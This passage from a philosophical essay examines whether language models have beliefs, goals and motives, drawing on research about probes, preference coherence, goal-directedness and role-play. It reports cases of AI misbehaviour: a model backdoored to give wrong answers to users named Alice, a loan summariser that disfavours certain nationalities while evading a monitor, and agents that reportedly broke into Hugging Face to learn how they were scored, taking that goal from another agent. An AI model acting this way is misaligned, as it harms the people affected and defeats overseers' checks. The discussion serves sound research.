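Even a successful test of this kind shows only that the model uses the representation to answer questions about truth. A belief should also influence what the model does when nobody asks about it, as in the umbrella example. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) checks probes against five criteria, including whether they work in new domains and whether interventions change the output, but leaves testing logical reasoning to later research. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that nobody had comprehensive tests for use across different tasks.

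Tests that edit a model's beliefs are hard to design. An experimenter who edits grammatical number knows which verb form the model should then write, but the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. Knowing the truth helps both a model that is trying to inform its user and one that is trying to deceive him, but they would use it to write opposite things.

### Two unknowns

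*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in the middle of a motorway to show that safety depends on both goals and beliefs. The drone's goal may be to cause an accident, or it may be trying to deliver the pizza with a map that wrongly marks the motorway as the customer's address. The example also shows how hard it is to infer either a goal or a belief from a single act. We can look at the drone's other deliveries, and if it finds every other address, the map is probably at fault. With a dog, we can usually assume either the goal or the belief and infer the other. A hungry dog wants its bone, so we can infer where it thinks the bone is from where it digs.

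It is harder to tell what a model believes or wants if it only converses. If it writes that the museum is closed on Mondays, it may believe this and want to help, or believe the opposite and want to keep the visitor away. Or it may be playing a character who would say so. With a person, we can often compare what she says with what she does. Someone who says the ice is safe but won't step on it probably doesn't believe it is. Saying things is nearly all a conversational model does, so we have little other behavior to compare its words with.

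*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes how uncertainty about models' beliefs and goals makes deception detectors hard to test. Researchers need examples in which they are confident that a model was deceiving someone. Other researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model may only be carrying out a trained response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may understand that whining misleads its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely.

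They add that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes rather than make it lie. A model that contradicts itself across conversations may be sincere each time. They consider it difficult at best to attribute beliefs and goals to current models, and think the evidence may not determine a single answer.

One response is to look for beliefs that stay consistent across many questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, asked models several related questions and treated the answers as beliefs only if they agreed. Larger models passed these checks more often.

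*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's behaviour is coherent enough to be explained by a single belief. If a model acts as though it has a belief about how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, for example, then one number for that belief should predict its answers to several different questions about the patient. The paper applies this test to screening patients for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The probability a model states when asked is a relatively good measure of the number that predicts its answers, especially in highly capable models.

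This result bears on Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street's argument that no current method of measuring a model's confidence is reliable. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, a stated probability depends partly on the random selection of tokens, the consistency of repeated answers depends on settings that the user controls, and the probability of a word is not the same as confidence in a claim. If a stated probability also predicts the model's other decisions, chance can't be the main influence on it. But the test only shows that the model behaves as though it has a belief. Someone who follows Davidson would still want to know whether an internal state causes both the stated probability and the decisions.

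Engineers can avoid having to infer a system's beliefs and preferences by building them as separate parts. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe an artificial agent that moves through a T-shaped maze, where it may find cheese or get a shock. One part of its program holds probabilities for the state of the maze, and another records which observations it prefers. It chooses actions by combining the two. An experimenter can therefore change its preferences without changing its beliefs. Language models have no such division, so researchers have to infer both from the same behaviour or activations. Even in the maze, though, a component isn't a desire just because its designers call it a preference, since a thermostat's designers could call its temperature setting a preference too.

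### Stated preferences and pursued goals

If a model has goals, we might expect it to have consistent preferences between outcomes. For example, if it prefers a bicycle to a kettle and a kettle to a mug, it should also prefer the bicycle to the mug. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in 2025 by repeatedly asking models to choose between two outcomes. They assigned each outcome a value, with some room for uncertainty, and checked how well these values predicted the choices. They found that larger models' choices were more coherent and fitted such values better, and concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

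Ariba Khan and colleagues reached a much more sceptical conclusion in the same year. They studied surveys meant to measure models' cultural values and found that the answers shifted when the questions were presented slightly differently. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also poorly predicted its agreement on others, and prompting it to adopt a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects. They argue that an experimenter who tries only one format may mistake an effect of the format for a property of the model.

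Both results can be correct. Mazeika and colleagues averaged choices over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between them. Averaging can reveal a stable tendency that a single answer might not show. But on the standard account, desires must explain particular acts. If the order of the options determined a particular choice, the model's average preference doesn't explain that choice.

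Forced choices can also make indifference look like a preference. Someone who thinks two strangers' lives are equally valuable, but has to name one to save, may name whoever comes to mind first. If that is usually the same person, her answers will look like a consistent ranking. Experimenters can reduce this problem by letting the model say that it values the options equally.

A choice on a questionnaire may also have little to do with what a model works towards. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal they have been given. They first estimated a model's abilities from smaller tasks, then calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully. Its goal-directedness is

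(actual score − score of random behaviour) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − score of random behaviour).

As an invented example, suppose random behaviour scores 20 and a model scores 65 but is capable of 80. Its goal-directedness is (65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.75. A weaker model that scores 50, the most it is capable of, gets the full 1, although it achieves less. The measure distinguishes failing to use an ability from lacking it, which a score on a planning test can't do.

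Everitt and colleagues tested models on tasks involving simulated blocks and found that most fell short of full goal-directedness. For example, a model might measure a block accurately when that was the whole task, but take too few measurements when it needed the heights to build a tower. Each model fell short by a fairly consistent amount across tasks, and prompts urging it to try harder had only a moderate effect.

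Some of the shortfall may reflect the difficulty of combining several steps, which the smaller tasks don't measure. The experimenters also supplied the goal, so a score of 1 would show that the model pursued it fully, but not that the model had any goals before it read the prompt. An employee who works hard at whatever her manager asks might score 1 too. We assume she also has her own aims, such as keeping her job, but the measure wouldn't detect them.

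### Goals from reinforcement learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system can get goals from the way it learned, so a machine's goals need not be its developers' goals. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of simple actions. A bird that tries pecking at red pellets finds them tasty. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state goes with red pellets. For Dretske, the state has become a simple belief that governs the pecking, so the pecking is an action. A thermostat doesn't act in this sense, because it reacts to cold by design rather than through learning.

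Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, also meets these conditions. During training, a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas comes to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin thinks it lacks goals because its outputs don't affect what happens to it next. Its label for one picture doesn't change which picture follows, and training supplies the correct label every time.

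In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. It may have to do something that earns nothing now in order to reach a reward later. One common method keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the system moves that estimate in the direction of the error

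*R* + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a program playing a game has to pick up a key, which earns no points, and then open a door, which earns 10 and ends the game. Its estimate of each action's value starts at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the door with the key, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. This estimate rises only because picking up the key leads to opening the door. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and argues that systems that learn this way are agents in a minimal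 sense, while AlexNet is not.

Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that some of these systems can reasonably be said to act for reasons. These systems have a model of their surroundings and can use it to search forward through the results of different actions before choosing one. The program with the key doesn't do this, because its stored estimate only records that picking up the key has led to reward. A program that searched forward would represent the open door as the result of an action and choose the action to bring about that result.

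By this argument, a base model resembles AlexNet. Its training text is fixed, so its prediction of one word doesn't change which word comes next, and the correct word is always available. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each word an assistant writes becomes part of its next input. If the reward arrives only at the end of the reply, the first words can matter because of what they lead to. When developers reward whole tasks, actions such as searching a file or running a test can matter in the same way. Millière and Buckner accept that many agent systems arguably meet Butlin's standard for agency. But Butlin also distinguishes agency from desire, which requires a system to reason with its goals and to acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most agent systems get their goals from their designers, so they don't have desires in this sense.

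Smith and colleagues discuss a case that shows how much Butlin's weaker condition leaves open. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. They deliberately biased the rewards in favour of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch.

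The training strengthened this behavior because of its results, so it is instrumental in roughly Butlin's sense. But when the model writes a harsh summary, it may be planning to get the application rejected without the monitor noticing, or it may have a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow. Researchers could help settle this with a test like the one psychologists use on rats. If they told the model that the second copy ignored the tone of the summaries, a model that was planning would have less reason to be harsh, while one with a habit would probably stay harsh.

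### The network, the conversation and the character

Even if a goal explains what a model does, it isn't obvious what has the goal. The same network may help one user argue for a tax while helping another argue against it. If the network itself had the goal of persuading people in both cases, its goals would contradict each other.

The philosopher David Chalmers has considered several possibilities for what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. It could be the trained model itself, a copy of it running on particular hardware, or something that lasts only as long as one conversation. A copy on particular hardware is a poor candidate, because a company may use one machine for the first reply in a conversation and another for the second, and each machine may handle many conversations at once. The conversation fits better with how users think of the assistant, since it contains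 what the assistant has said and agreed to. But then the assistant would come into existence with the first message, and opening a new window would produce another assistant.

Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" to discuss these options without first settling whether any of them has a mind. A system quasi-believes that the museum is closed if interpreting it as believing this makes sense of its behaviour. Quasi-desires work the same way. A sceptic can therefore describe a model as having both and still deny that it really believes or wants anything. In other work described by Millière and Buckner, Chalmers proposes looking inside networks for attitudes that resemble beliefs and desires but need not have all the features of human ones.

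Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A language model may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. They conclude that the network maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than a single character with one object in mind, and that each new word narrows the range.

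This argument is persuasive for a model that has only the conversation's text to rely on. But a reasoning model can write "the object is a teapot" in its hidden chain of thought before the questions begin, and an agent system can save the word in a file. If its later answers depend on that record, it has settled on an object, though the choice is recorded in text and not necessarily in the network.

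A common reply to the role-play account is that a consistently played character has goals in every sense that matters for prediction. If an assistant always tries to finish a task, looks for another route when one fails and resists distractions, we can predict its behaviour by treating it as wanting to finish, even if it is only playing a character who wants to. The consequences would also be the same, because an agent system playing a thief with access to a real bank account would really move the money. Shanahan and his co-authors accept that a model that only plays a threatened character could cause as much harm as a person who felt threatened.

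The reply works as long as the character stays the same. If a few words in a web page can turn a careful assistant into a reckless one, we also need to explain the change. The careful character's goals can't explain it, so we have to look at the network and its training, or at the prompt. Smith and colleagues raise a related problem about tests in which researchers ask a model to play a deceptive character. If the model then says something false, it may be trying to deceive someone, or it may just be following the instruction. One way to investigate is to change the consequences of staying in character, for example by telling the model that a real person will rely on its answer.

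Goals might also belong to a whole agent system. A coding agent may keep a file that begins "Goal: get every test to pass" and return to it after hundreds of calls to the network, so the goal outlasts any single call. The note is a goal because of what it leads the system to do, not because of its English wording, so we have to find out its effects to identify the system's goal. If the software around the network reversed every instruction when it read the file, the same note would lead the system to work towards breaking the tests.

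The system may also have a goal that none of its parts has. A commenter in the online discussion *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* compares agent systems to corporations, which often achieve long-term goals that the people doing the work don't personally share. A company may spend decades expanding into Asia even though its staff come and go and most of them may care more about their salaries. Similarly, a network might only write a plausible next step each time, while the loop of notes, tools and repeated calls keeps the whole system working toward the goal. This would be compatible with Butlin's argument if reinforcement learning had shaped the network to do its part, but the goal would then depend on the surrounding software as well as the network.

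### Explaining conduct by motives

In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how their evaluation was scored, not by stealing the answers. Accepting such an explanation commits people to different claims depending on how they understand motives.

She at least commits herself to predictions about what would have happened under different conditions. If the agents had already known how the scoring worked, they should have been less likely to break in, and leaving the answers unprotected somewhere else should have made little difference. These predictions could be wrong, so the explanation is more than a figure of speech. For Dennett, the agents had the motive if enough such predictions succeed. Levine takes a similar view. He agrees that calculators have no goals, but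 says that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person who runs it asks what it was trying to do.

On Davidson's account, the motive must also have caused the conduct. List (2025) makes a related demand in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He requires that an AI system with free will be an intentional agent, have alternatives to choose from, and have intentional states that make the difference to what it does. The last condition matters because an explanation can fit someone's behaviour without identifying its cause. The horse Clever Hans behaved as though he wanted to get his sums right, but his questioner's posture made the difference to his answers.

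According to Levine, the people who investigated the incident relied on transcripts of the agents' chains of thought. A motive stated in a transcript could be a plausible story about behaviour that had another cause. But in Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment, written reasoning helped to determine the model's moves. If the same is true of agent systems, a stated aim may help cause the agent's behaviour. Researchers could test this by rewriting the stated aim partway through a simulated task and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

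Levine also writes that hundreds of the agents adopted a goal, hacking the site, that came from another AI agent and not from a human. A goal that comes from someone else can still be one's own, as when a volunteer takes up a friend's campaign and continues after the friend has lost interest. To judge whether the agents had made this goal their own, we would want to know whether they kept pursuing it after the messages urging it stopped, or when it conflicted with their other instructions. If they dropped it at once, a general readiness to go along with requests might explain their conduct better.

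Accepting that a system has a motive doesn't require holding it responsible. List notes that judges distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and that they usually look for both choice and control before holding someone responsible. A dog that steals a sausage has a motive, but its owner has to pay for it. Similarly, investigators can use an AI agent's motive to explain what it did and still hold the company that ran it liable.

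Anyone who wants to prevent a repetition has to decide whether the motive belonged to the network or to the particular system using it. If training gave the network a strong tendency to find out how it is being scored, that tendency may reappear in any system that uses the network, whatever character it plays. If the motive came from one system's instructions and messages, changing those may be enough. Running the same network with different instructions, and a different network with the same instructions, would help show which explanation is right.
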